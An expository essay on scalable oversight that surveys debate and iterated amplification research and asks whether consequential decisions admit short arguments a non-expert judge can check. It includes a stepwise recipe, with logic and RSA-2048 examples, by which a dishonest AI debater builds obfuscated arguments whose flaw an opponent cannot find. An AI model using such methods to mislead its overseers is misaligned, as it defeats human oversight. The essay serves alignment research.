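# Whether Consequential Real-World Decisions Have Short Justifications That a Judge Can Check

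## What debate and decomposition need from a decision

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on work that people cannot judge directly. Developers shape much of what an AI system does by having a person, or a model standing in for one, mark its outputs as good or bad, and then training it to produce more of the good kind. This works as long as the person can tell good from bad. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) lists tasks where nobody can do this, including making economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. People could judge an economic policy by waiting several years to see how the economy did, but a system learns very slowly from feedback that arrives so late.

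Rewarding answers that merely look good doesn't help. In *Writeup*, an account of experiments at OpenAI in 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare this to hiring a physicist and paying them based on how good their answers look to a layperson. The physicist then has no reason to be careful about anything the layperson would miss.

Debate and decomposition are two proposals for helping people judge claims they could not judge directly. Debate is a training method in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a judge, who knows less than they do, picks the winner. Decomposition means splitting a question into subquestions whose answers together settle it. Both assume that a hard claim can be broken into steps, and that a person who could not judge the whole claim can judge a single step. Better AI systems and better rules can make a correct judgment more likely, but only if the argument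 for the decision can be broken down this way. Researchers disagree about how many important decisions have such an argument.

### Why a judge might manage one step

Checking is often easier than doing. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed debate, gives the example of a simulated robot doing a backflip. A person may be unable to steer the robot through a backflip but can still see whether it landed. Some answers have flaws too subtle for the person to notice alone, but the person may see them once somebody points them out. The criticism can also be mistaken, so somebody else should be free to challenge it, and so on until the remaining dispute is simple enough to judge.

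Checking one step can also require less knowledge than checking the whole argument. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long in mathematics that the judge has never studied. The debaters agree that a certain "free functor" is the left adjoint of a "forgetful functor", that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. They disagree about whether the free functor is unique. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that the disputed statement follows from the other three. Irving and colleagues expect this example to make readers uneasy, and it should. They leave it to experiments to determine whether people can reliably check inferences full of unfamiliar words.

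### One round of each

In an example from Irving and colleagues, two debaters, Alice and Bob, debate where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater resigns because they no longer expect another statement to change the judge's mind. The judge then names a winner, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. Alice cannot switch to Hawaii partway through, because Bali was already a sufficient reply to Alaska. After training, the developer can skip the argument and take the system's opening answer. The hope is that a system expecting a good opponent will open with an answer it can defend.

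Larger questions need more structure. A claim tree starts with a claim and branches into supporting subclaims, which have their own subclaims, and so on down to the leaves, which the judge decides directly. Barnes and colleagues wrote rules for human debaters that follow this pattern. In each round, both sides support their position with two to four subclaims, in at most 250 characters, and object to parts of the other side's argument. One contested objection becomes the topic of the next round. The judge rules only on the last round, which should concern something very narrow, and that ruling decides the whole debate. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading and deciding.

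Decomposition starts from the same kind of question but has no opponent. Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. A person asks one copy of an AI system which design is more useful, asks another which costs more in total, and asks a third to look for risks, then decides based on their answers. Subquestions can split further, such as usefulness into routes, capacity and waiting times, so decomposition also forms a tree. Iterated amplification is the training method built on this process. The developer trains the system to give directly the answer that the person and the copies reached together, then gives the person copies of the improved system and repeats. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the researcher Beth Barnes compared the two methods using the choice of a destination. Decomposition passes the sub-tasks to copies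 of a model, while in debate two models each propose a destination and criticise the other's proposal.

Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, and it learned them almost as fast as a system trained on the true answers. But a hand-written program split up the problems, and they say the experiments do not show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks. They argue that people can by analogy with organisations, which often outperform individuals. If ten copies of a system working together do 10% better than one copy alone, the result is good enough to train on, but a judge deciding whether to trust a particular answer needs much more than that.

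### Four conditions

Such a judge needs a compact verifiable justification, which is an argument the judge can trust after checking a small number of steps, each within the judge's competence. An argument of this kind meets four conditions, each of which appears as an assumption somewhere in the literature on debate.

1. The judge needs to check few steps.
2. Each of those steps is within the judge's competence.
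3. The steps together suffice for the conclusion.
4. A debater who knows that the conclusion is false can find the faulty step.

The number of checks has to be small, but the argument itself may be enormous. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system may reach an answer by a short computation whose human-readable version is far too long for the system to write out. Checking is limited partly by time and partly by error. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, model a reviewer who rejects a claim as soon as one check fails and who sometimes gets a check wrong. If the reviewer gets each check right 95% of the time and everything else goes well, a true claim has about a 77% chance of passing five checks and about a 36% chance of passing twenty. Adding checks therefore rejects more true claims as well as more false ones.

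Competence is hard to guarantee, because splitting a hard judgment can produce smaller hard judgments. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, separate crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what counts as correct, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may differ. Deciding whether an AI system is safe might involve asking how relevant one laboratory experiment is to that system, which is a fuzzy question at the bottom of the tree. Existing protocols assume that a single person can answer such a question clearly and correctly. Bowkis and colleagues think decomposition still helps if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole, but they say how often that holds is an open question. Zhang and colleagues describe discouraging experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid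 arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

The third condition concerns how the steps combine. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, define it precisely using a "one-step aggregator", which is a simple rule, agreed in advance, that returns the correct answer to the claim whenever it receives the correct answers to the subclaims. "The claim is true if every subclaim is true" is one such rule, and "the claim is true if most of them are" is another. An argument can fail this condition even when every subclaim is correct. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that dishonest debaters made arguments of this kind, whose overall implication was misleading. Barnes and Christiano's fix was to let the debaters argue about the implication as a separate claim. That may not be enough for evidence that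 comes in degrees. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest an AI system is safe but all rely on the same unstated assumption. Counted as ten independent reasons, they look overwhelming, but an error in that assumption could undermine all ten.

The last condition lets a judge check so little of the tree. A correct leaf is evidence about the rest of the tree only if the opponent would have steered towards a bad leaf had one existed. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference organiser checking a schedule for clashes. If the schedule violates one of its 200 requirements, a random check has a 1 in 200 chance of finding the clash. A debater who knows where the clash is finds it on the first try, but one who knows only that it exists is hardly more likely to find it than the organiser. A long argument with a few wrong steps that neither debater can locate is called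 an obfuscated argument.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer would have to show to use debate training as grounds for arguing that an AI system is safe. Their assumptions include reliable human judgments and the absence of obfuscated arguments. They did not think anyone could yet make a strong argument on this basis, but were hopeful about improving it.

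### What it is not

A short explanation can be quick to read but impossible for the reader to check. People easily mistake such an explanation for a compact justification, which a reader can check. Zhang and colleagues cite a fact-checking study in which a language model's explanations made people faster but also led them to accept convincing wrong answers.

A justification also does not have to report the real cause of anyone's belief. An expert may reach a conclusion through instinct and shortcuts, then defend it with an argument that is structured quite differently. Barnes and Christiano say that even an honest debater may have to do this, since the judge does not share the debater's instincts. Zhang and colleagues base their method on this separation, so the user checks the content of the argument without learning how the system produced it. Conversely, "I have seen hundreds of these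 and this one is bad" may be an accurate account of why somebody believes something, but the judge can check only the speaker's reliability.

A third case is a formula that predicts well. Christiano and colleagues remark that if an outside measure of a transit system's quality existed, nobody would need to break the question into parts, because an AI system could search for whatever predictor worked best. People would trust such a predictor because of its record, and it may have no steps that a judge could follow. Barnes and colleagues found a small example of this in a question about slinkies. Videos show what the spring does, but their debaters could not easily find a compelling explanation of why. They decided to avoid such questions because they don't expect debate to work when a debater's only argument is that the evidence shows it.

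### A bridge, argued twice

In an invented example, an official has to decide whether to close a road bridge. She is not a structural engineer, but she can multiply, read a drawing and use a thickness gauge.

Suppose first that there is a load calculation. A steel girder spans 20 metres, and under the heaviest permitted traffic each metre carries 40 kilonewtons. The textbook formula for a beam resting on two supports puts the greatest bending moment at 40 × 20² / 8 = 2,000 kilonewton-metres. The girder could take 2,250 when new, but rust has thinned its flanges from 20 millimetres to 15, and now it can take only 1,750. The town's rule is to close any bridge whose load exceeds its strength. If Alice argues for keeping the bridge open, her claim tree has to contain the old strength, and under it the leaf "the flanges are 20 millimetres thick". Bob challenges only that leaf. The official measures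 the flanges with a gauge, finds that they are 15 millimetres thick, and rules against Alice.

Now suppose nobody has calculated anything. An inspector with thirty years' experience stands under the bridge while lorries cross it, and says to close it today. When the official asks why, he says the deck sounds wrong, one joint clatters late, and the handrail keeps shaking after the lorry has gone.

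| Condition | Load calculation | Inspector's unease |
|---|---|---|
| Few steps | Met. One gauge reading settles the dispute. | Met in form only. There is one step, "he is right". |
| Within the judge's competence | Met. She reads a gauge and checks a multiplication. | Not met. She hears the clatter and can't tell a dangerous one from a harmless one. |
| Steps suffice | Met, given the town's rule. | Not met. Plenty of sound bridges clatter, and he can't say what makes this one different. |
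| Faulty step can be found | Met. Bob knows which figure is out of date. | Not met. If he is wrong, he has misweighed a whole impression, and no single step contains the mistake. |

The entry about the town's rule matters because, without it, the calculation shows that the girder is overloaded but not whether closing the bridge is better than banning heavy lorries.

The inspector may still be right, since there could be a cracked weld that no calculation included. The conditions are about whether a judge can check an argument, not how likely it is to be true. The official could also send a crew to open up the joint, or find out how often the inspector's earlier alarms proved justified. Opening the joint might produce an argument like the first one. Looking up his record would give her a reason to trust him, but she still couldn't see how he reached his judgment.

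### Four views

Researchers disagree about how many important decisions resemble the calculation and what a supervisor should do about the rest. Irving and colleagues hope that a judge need only follow one path through an argument, however large it is, because strong opponents will lead the judge to the point that matters. Barnes and Christiano, after watching human debaters exploit this reliance on a single path, came to believe that many important decisions have no argument that a judge can check. Work by Li and colleagues supports the intermediate view that a judge can check robust arguments, whose conclusions survive a few wrong steps, but not fragile ones. A fourth view is that when a judge can't check an argument, the supervisor should stop asking for one and find grounds to trust the source of the judgment instead.

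## The view that one path through a large argument is enough

Irving and colleagues accept that the full reason for an answer, including every relevant point, the replies to each point, and the replies to those, may be far too large for anyone to read. They don't think the judge has to read it. Suppose the argument is a tree in which each claim rests on three subclaims, with twelve levels of splits. The tree has 3¹² leaves, or about 531,000. In each round of a debate, the opponent attacks only the subclaim that looks weakest, so after twelve rounds the judge rules on one leaf.

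The leaf at the end of the path is evidence about the other leaves only because a capable opponent chose it. This view therefore depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues call this their central claim, and they say it is an empirical question whether it holds in any particular setting.

Most long arguments are long because they cover many subarguments, and on this view a debate can be short because it follows only one of them. Other arguments seem to be a single long chain, but a debater can turn the chain into a shallow tree by stating what holds at the halfway point. The opponent then says which half contains the mistake. Repeating this on the chosen half reduces a chain of 1,000 steps to a single step in ten rounds.

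Irving and colleagues tried a small version of this with images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only the six pixels they revealed. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels. The dishonest debater had to name a wrong digit at the start and stick to it. Without that rule, accuracy was only 74.4%, which suggests that a single path is much weaker evidence when the dishonest debater can change its answer along the way. The experiment was an easy case because every image had a right answer and neither debater could lie about a pixel.

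### The comparison with polynomial space

The theoretical case comes from computer science, where researchers classify problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program, H, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question q. They then ask which questions H can settle as the debaters make more statements, x, y and so on.

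| Statements before H rules | The answer is yes if | Class of questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | H accepts q | P |
| One | some x makes H accept | NP |
| Two | some x makes H accept, whatever y the opponent replies | Σ₂P |
| A number that grows with the question | the same pattern holds through all the alternating replies | PSPACE |

With no statements, the judge can answer only what it can work out alone. One statement lets it check an answer that it could not have found, as a person can check a completed sudoku. A second statement lets an opponent point out a flaw in that answer, and a third can point out a flaw in the objection. If the number of statements can grow with the size of the question, a theorem shows that for any question in PSPACE (polynomial space) there is a fast judge, and a debate of manageable length, for which perfect play gives the right answer. PSPACE contains every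 question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took.

Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can do this. There are 172 primes below 1,024. Suppose Alice says 173. Bob makes her split the range, and she claims 97 below 512 and 76 from 512 up. The upper half really has 75, so Bob challenges that figure and she has to split it again. After ten halvings one number remains, say 1,001, and Alice has to call it prime. The judge finds that it is 7 × 11 × 13 and rules against her, having only added, subtracted and tested one number. If Alice had said 172, every challenge would have ended at a true statement. The same method would settle a dispute about how many primes have up to a hundred digits in about 333 rounds, although nobody could list all the numbers in that range.

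Irving and colleagues call these results only analogies and don't expect practical machine learning to answer everything in PSPACE. They take the comparison to mean that, in theory, the ability of the AI systems and the people training them would limit what debate can achieve, rather than the weakness of the judge. They also require the evidence that debaters reveal to be genuine. Two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin.

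### A judge from 1800

A human judge needs words and concepts as well as arithmetic. In 2022 a critic of debate illustrated this with a story about a time traveller who tries to convince a random person in 1800 that the traveller played the video game Fortnite that day. An opponent equally knowledgeable about the modern world argues that this is false. The critic thought the traveller would first have to establish that electricity, computers, video games and the internet exist, and that the listener would find most of this nearly impossible to verify.

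The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that the traveller would not have to establish all of it. A tree of arguments would have to exist that justifies the claim using only things the judge already knows or can easily check. The tree might have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ nodes, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but nobody writes it out, because the debate follows only one path through it. That path might pass through a dispute about electricity and end at something the judge can test, such as whether two balloons repel each other after being rubbed on hair. The judge will still not understand computers afterwards. Shah doesn't think they need to, since he wants debate to produce good verdicts even when it cannot make the judge understand the subject.

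The critic asked why one path should be enough when a claim has several parts. The traveller, for example, has to show both that the game exists and that they played it. An opponent who lost the argument about the game's existence could say "fine, but you still didn't play it". Shah answered that the opponent gets only one try, so they should attack the weaker part, and they lose if that fails. The judge then can't explain why the other part is true, but has a reason to believe it, because an opponent who wanted to win chose not to attack it. The critic accepted this.

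The critic also wondered whether some ideas are beyond any human judge, as quantum physics seems to be beyond a dog. Shah agreed that debates judged by dogs would fail. He thinks people are different, because a person who could spend a billion years on an idea, examining where each piece came from and what it added, would eventually understand it. That study would form an enormous tree, and a debate could take one path through it. The critic dropped his objection in principle but still expected practical trouble with ideas that take many generations to explain.

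The critic's longest-held objection concerned a case in which both debaters know that the judge's physics is fundamentally wrong. The honest debater has to establish a new theory, while the dishonest one can argue from what the judge already believes. Shah conceded that a short debate would favour the dishonest debater here. The critic later decided that the honest debater could start by pointing out inconsistencies in the familiar physics and then introduce the new theory gradually. He came to think that, with well-intentioned judges, the only real problem was whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. He remained less confident than Shah that debates would always converge on the most reasonable answer.

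Shah's reply removes the need to understand the whole tree, but a path through a tree of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ nodes is still long. It has about a thousand steps if every claim splits in two, and about five hundred if every claim splits in four. The judge may have to rule only on the last step, so most of the work falls on the debaters. But the opponent has to choose the right branch at every step, because a wrong choice can lead to a sound leaf beneath a false claim. If the opponent chooses correctly 99.9% of the time and cannot recover from a wrong choice, they find the flaw in about 99% of debates with twelve steps and about 37% of debates with a thousand.

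Shah expects useful paths to be much shorter than that. In another exchange he sketched one in which an inventor claims that a box produces endless electricity. The opponent says that energy is conserved, that electricity is a form of energy, that the box has no infinite source of energy, and that the claim is therefore false. The inventor has to dispute one of these. If he picks the conservation of energy, the opponent can support it with subclaims such as "experimenters have tested this many times" and "there is an overwhelming scientific consensus". The debate could reach something concrete within a few rounds.

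The sketch is plausible, but it is shorter because it relies on the authority of scientists. Shah said that a version without that appeal was probably possible but would be larger, and that he didn't know the evidence for conservation of energy well enough to write it. The other participant objected that the judge might not be able to understand what "energy" or "conservation" means. Shah doubts that developers will face such a large gap between the debaters and the judge. He would have developers improve their systems in stages, so that the debaters are never much more capable than the people judging them.

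### How much the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, work out how little of a debate a judge needs to read. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge must look at to be sure of reaching the right verdict. The measure counts only what the judge reads, so the debaters can write as much as they like.

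Their main method is cross-examination, in which one debater writes out an entire computation and the other points to a single mistake in it. Suppose the computation is a circuit of a million gates, each of which takes two bits and returns one. Alice claims that the final output is 0 and writes down the value of every gate. Bob replies with the number of one gate, which takes 20 bits to write because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The judge reads those 20 bits, the value Alice wrote for that gate, and the values of its two inputs, for a total of 23 bits. An AND gate, for example, returns 1 only if both of its inputs are 1, so Alice loses if Bob names an AND gate for which she wrote the inputs 1 and 0 and the output 1.

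If Alice's answer is wrong, Bob can always find such a gate. He goes through her values in order and stops at the first that differs from the true one. The inputs to that gate are correct, so the output she gave for it cannot follow from them. If all of Alice's values are right, and the output really is 0, there is no such gate for Bob to find. In general the judge reads log₂(size) + 3 bits, where "size" is the number of gates. Doubling the number of gates adds one bit, and a computation of a billion gates needs about 33.

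Most of those bits only specify where the judge should look. The judge makes just one check, which matters because people make mistakes. The reviewer described earlier, who gets 5% of checks wrong, would reject most true claims that required twenty separate checks, but here would make only one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues go on to prove a general version of this result. If debate can decide a question with a transcript of manageable length and a fast judge, the number of bits the judge has to read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. The judge can't read much less than that, because a judge needs at least log₂(n) bits whenever the answer depends on all n bits of the question. For questions of this kind, optimists therefore have a very good answer to the worry that a judge would have to check too much.

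The proof assumes the other three conditions for a compact justification. The judge is competent to check any single gate, because doing so only requires looking at a table of four rows. Everyone knows the circuit in advance and agrees that its output is the answer, so nobody can dispute whether the steps suffice. The debaters are all-powerful, so one of them always finds the mistake. The question must also be a fixed function from a string of bits to yes or no.

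The load calculation for the bridge comes close to this form, because the town has a rule that turns a few measurements into a decision. Questions like "should we close the bridge, given that the inspector is uneasy?" or "which of these two transit systems would be more useful?" don't have this form until somebody chooses which facts count and how to combine them. Once everyone accepts those choices, checking the result can take very little work, but the theorem doesn't help make them, and it can't show how many real decisions allow such agreement.

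Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models would be this efficient, and how that efficiency would change when the judge has to consult human values. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) already allows for weaker debaters, with protocols in which the honest side needs only a manageable amount of computation. Buhl and colleagues point out that obfuscated arguments still need a separate solution.

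### Intuitions as leaves

Shah has also described a kind of case that seems hardest for his own side. *Intuition*, an essay on whether people can solve hard problems by breaking them into pieces, quotes him on the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. Given a very difficult problem, Ramanujan would see at once that the answer should be a continued fraction, ask himself which one, and then know it. Shah remarked that this does not sound very decomposable.

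Optimists can reply that debate doesn't require anyone to remove intuition from an argument. *Intuition* points out that every debate ends with the judge considering the final statement and deciding, a step that nobody breaks down further. That step can be just a human reaction. In the vacation example, Irving and colleagues need only a judge who can say which of two destinations is better. If Alice names anything other than the best destination, Bob names a better one and wins, so Alice has to open with the best. A hundred destinations make 4,950 possible pairs, but the judge compares only one pair and doesn't have to explain the preference.

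When a path through the argument ends in a question the judge can answer by intuition, no one has to state the rule behind the answer. This helps with decisions that depend on what people want. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* starts from the premise that human values are too complex to describe with simple rules, and notes that people can have correct intuitions about values without being able to state the rules behind them.

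A debater needs an argument to back up an intuition, but can find that argument afterwards. *Intuition* gives the example of a mathematician who immediately feels that a conjecture is true and finds a short proof two minutes later. Ramanujan's flashes of insight are therefore no obstacle to debate, as long as somebody can prove that his continued fraction is correct.

Without a proof, the judge can rely only on their own intuitions. People usually build new intuitions by working through many cases, often over years, and a debate is far too short for that. A developer can start with an expert as the judge, but the expert will hardly gain any more intuitions from there. "That clatter is dangerous" could be a leaf only if the judge were the bridge inspector rather than the official.

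On the AXRP podcast, Barnes describes an AI debater that relies on a rule of thumb because the rule worked on all of its training data. To check this, the judge would have to go through the data, and do so again each time such a claim came up. She thinks debate works badly for this kind of knowledge, or is at best an extremely inefficient way to extract it.

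## The view that many important decisions have no checkable argument

Barnes's point about rules of thumb goes back to a distinction in her December 2020 report with Christiano on a series of debates between people. Their working hypothesis was that a person or an AI system can know something in broadly two ways, either by reasoning step by step, as in logic or a computation, or by learning from data, generalising from many cases to the next one. Debate checks step-by-step reasoning. They had hoped that it could also check much of what a system learns from data, because a long argument with understandable steps might lead to the same conclusion, even if the system had never reasoned that way.

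The debates persuaded Barnes and Christiano that this was too optimistic. They came to think that a judge can trust an argument only if checking random steps would be enough to expose a flaw. The argument must therefore be small, or stay correct unless many of its steps are wrong. They also believe that "many important decisions can't be justified" by arguments of either kind. They have much more evidence for their claim about debate than for this claim about decisions.

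### What experts can't write out

Experts are often justified in being 90% confident in an answer. Barnes and Christiano's case about decisions starts from their view that experts can much less often write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that establishes the answer with that confidence and lets a layperson understand and verify every step.

On this view, many important decisions have no checkable argument partly because experts have concepts that make their arguments short. A physicist might solve a puzzle about a swinging ball in two lines by tracking its energy. Someone without the concept of energy would need to work through the forces on the ball at each moment. The physicist's confidence that energy is the right thing to track comes partly from having solved hundreds of similar puzzles, and that experience isn't in the two lines.

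The gap therefore depends on the judge as well as the decision. Another physicist would accept the two lines, so a developer could sometimes close the gap by hiring a better judge. That stops working once an AI system has useful concepts that no person has. Barnes and Christiano do not list decisions that fall into the gap or estimate how common they are, so "many" is their judgment.

In principle, a debater could defend a learned rule of thumb the way Alice defended her count of primes, by repeatedly splitting the training data in half. On AXRP, Barnes says this is unreasonable in practice because an efficient system keeps the rule but not the record of how it did on each example, so neither debater knows which half to challenge.

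### A recipe for arguments that nobody can fault

If an expert's reasons become long once somebody spells them out for a layperson, honest debaters will often need long arguments. Dishonest debaters can make long arguments too, and Barnes and Christiano describe a fairly general way to do it:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Pick a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
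3. Make sure that the subclaim would really help your case if it were true, and that an honest debater might have made it.
4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer.
5. Do the same for each of those two claims, and keep going.

Suppose the bridge in the earlier example is unsafe and Alice has to defend keeping it open. She says that the clatter comes from a loose cover plate, and that if the plate is loose then the bridge is safe. The first claim is false if no plate is loose, and the second is false if one is, because the bridge is unsafe anyway. Bob is sure that the bridge is unsafe but doesn't know whether a plate is loose, so he doesn't know which claim to attack. The official could settle this round by sending somebody to look at the plate, so Alice does better with subclaims that nobody can easily check.

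A version in formal logic shows why the flaw gets harder to find with every round. Let F be the false conclusion, and let A, B and C be unrelated statements, each with a 50% chance of being true. "A ⇒ F" means "if A then F", and it is false only when A is true and F is false. The dishonest debater claims A and A ⇒ F. They support A with B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. They support A ⇒ F in the same way, using C. The argument now has four leaves, and exactly one of them is false:

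| If A is | and | the only false leaf is |
|---|---|---|
| true | C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| true | C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| false | B is true | B ⇒ A |
| false | B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |

Each row has a 25% chance of being the real one. Each further round of splitting doubles the number of leaves, but only one is ever false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 leaves. A debater who knows that F is false, but nothing about the other statements, can do no better than pick a leaf at random.

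In the circuit of a million gates, one mistake was also hidden among many correct entries, but Bob could find it because he could work out the true value of every gate. Here he knows that the conclusion is false but doesn't know which of the claims leading to it are true. The theorem about polynomial space avoids this problem by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the same pattern with RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. Anyone with a computer can run a test showing that it is not prime, but finding the two primes is extremely hard. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors. The honest debater reports the test result and offers a proof that the test works, which consists of a lemma and an argument that the test is reliable if the lemma is true. The dishonest debater picks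 a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factors below X and none above it, so it has none.

At least one of those two claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which. If they always knew which side of X to attack, they could find a factor by repeated halving in about a thousand rounds. So they can only say that the opposing argument must contain a mistake somewhere, since their own argument is good. The dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the test works.

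Barnes and Christiano admit that this example has a weakness, and they don't expect it to cause trouble in a real debate. The honest debater could explain to the judge that checking a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring a huge number. Failing to find a mistake in the proof is therefore good evidence that it is correct, while failing to find a factor is only weak evidence that none exists. When Daniel Filan raised a similar point on his podcast, AXRP, Barnes agreed that the proof would be fairly short and that finding a mistake in it would be much easier than finding the factors. She worried about cases where the difference between the arguments is less obvious. A dishonest debater could make a series of confusing claims about physics and support each with further claims, leaving an opponent certain that something is wrong but unsure what.

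### Why more checking doesn't help much

In a case like that, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says it is very unlikely to contain a flaw, and another who says it probably does. The steps that the judge checks all turn out to be correct if the argument is honest, and almost all of them do if it is dishonest.

Suppose the argument has 1,000 steps and a dishonest version has one bad step. A judge who checks steps at random, without repeats, has to check 950 of them for a 95% chance of finding the bad one. If steps can repeat, the judge needs about 2,995 checks. Partial checking gives little reassurance. A judge who starts out thinking the two versions equally likely, and who checks 500 different steps without making an error or finding a mistake, should still think there is a one in three chance that the argument is the dishonest one.

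Long arguments can also easily contain mistakes, even when the debater is honest. If each of 1,000 steps has an independent 99.9% chance of being correct, all of them are correct only about 37% of the time. Raising that to 90% would require each step to be about 99.99% reliable. So a dishonest debater who claims that such an argument probably contains a mistake may well be right, even when its conclusion is true.

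The debate rules let the honest side describe its uncertainty accurately. Bob can say that the plate has a 50% chance of being loose and that, if it is loose, Alice's other claim is certainly false. If he couldn't link the two claims this way, he would have to give each a separate 50% chance, as though both might be true. But the judge learns only what Bob believes, and a dishonest debater can make the same kind of statement about a sound argument.

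A reader of the report suggested that the honest debater should start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is of this deceptive type. For that to work, the honest debater has to show that nobody should expect to find a flaw in the argument even if it had one. They may not know this, or they may know it for reasons they can't explain. An experienced physicist might feel that one approach will get messy and that another would be cleaner, but that feeling comes from having solved a lot of problems, which is again knowledge learned from data. Barnes makes a related point on AXRP. An argument about mechanics that avoids energy might strike her as fishy, but in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like, and a judge will usually be in the same position.

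Barnes and Christiano also restate the problem using the classes of questions that Irving and colleagues used. If the debaters can do only a manageable amount of computation, the judge can trust only answers to questions in a class called MA, for which a debater could write out the entire argument and a fast judge could verify it with some randomly chosen checks. MA is close to NP, where a single statement is enough, and far short of PSPACE, the class that debate seemed to offer.

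A developer who can check that many steps hardly needs a debate. Both sides could write out their whole argument, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could check every line. This would still be useful, because the argument might be much too long for a person to check, but it would have to be small compared with the computation used to train the system.

Iterated amplification has the same weakness, even without a dishonest debater. Some ways of splitting up a question include subquestions that the system doesn't know how to answer, which leads to a wrong final answer. The person at the top can't always tell such a tree of subquestions from a good one without working through the whole tree. Later protocols, starting with prover-estimator debate in 2025, solve part of the problem.

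### The physics debates

Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that perfect play in a debate may be too hard to compute. Barnes and Christiano found that, in practice, people arguing in ordinary language could often produce dishonest arguments whose flaws were hard to find, and that these looked much like honest arguments. As far as they could tell, this was possible for every physics question they studied, including questions about melting icebergs with different things inside them, a circular train track, and a ball on a string. They chose judges who did well on a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics problem wrong. In the dishonest arguments they published, they saw no easy way to find the flaw except to look at every node of the argument tree, because nothing in the early splits showed which half contained it.

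The honest arguments were also large. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two of them, and each tree already had around 30 nodes with less than half of it expanded. The two sides often disagreed very little at the leaves, where the widest gap was between about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a leaf to favour the honest side, which they thought was probably too demanding. Even that would not be enough for the whole argument, because if a full tree has 60 nodes, each with an independent 99% chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are correct is only about 55%.

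Another honest tree, about three icebergs, had more than 20 nodes but had reached a leaf in only one branch. If the judge had ruled on one of the other branches, the honest debater would probably have lost. They would have had to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg.

The trees are strikingly large for puzzles that have definite answers and come from a well-understood area of physics. Many important decisions have neither advantage. Their trees may be bigger, but not necessarily, because the size of a tree also depends on what the judge already accepts. The official with the load calculation needed only one gauge reading because engineers had already done the hard reasoning and put it into a formula she was willing to accept. The debaters were trying to convince laypeople, starting from much more basic claims.

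The evidence about dishonest arguments is also weaker than the report's conclusions might suggest. Barnes says on AXRP that the team had not robustly shown by experiment that people can make such arguments. They wrote some, looked them over, and judged that someone who practised would get good at it. This left her pessimistic, but she doesn't think it should necessarily convince other people. The team also had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Shah, reviewing the report, called the problem challenging but wasn't sure it would arise in practice.

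### Mental operations that don't split

Obfuscated arguments are a problem for reasoning that somebody has already split into steps, but Rafael Harth's essay *Intuition* is about thinking that people can't split. Harth uses "primitives" to mean things a person's brain can do in one go. For most people, these include predicting where a thrown ball will land, knowing that 8 × 5 is 40, and picturing a hammer. The brain does a lot of work in each case, but the person notices only the result.

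Harth concludes that all thinking is like this. People don't call it intuition when they can explain the result afterwards, or when it doesn't seem impressive enough to need explaining. On this account, Ramanujan had an unusually powerful primitive rather than a special faculty. It took him straight from certain problems to solutions that most people couldn't have found in a month. A professional chess player similarly has primitives that turn a position into an estimate of how promising it is.

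Decomposition can't break up a primitive and, like debate, it leaves no time for the practice that builds new primitives. Harth mentions the popular claim that mastery takes 10,000 hours, though he doubts that it is literally true. Giving 10,000 people an hour each would not produce a master, because each person would have only an hour of practice and could pass on only what they can write down.

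Harth has a second reason to doubt that many short tasks can replace one long effort. He supposes that each subquestion a person asks increases their understanding by some fraction of what they already understand, because people who understand a problem better ask better questions about it. Progress then compounds. If somebody with one hour can ask 20 subquestions and each answer adds 50%, they end up with about 3,300 times the understanding they started with. Somebody working alone for years might gain only a thousandth as much from each question, or 0.05%, but would overtake them after about 16,000 questions and could keep going. The numbers are invented, and Harth says real progress is much less smooth. But if progress does compound, the number of times a person can go back and forth between asking and answering may matter more than how good each answer is.

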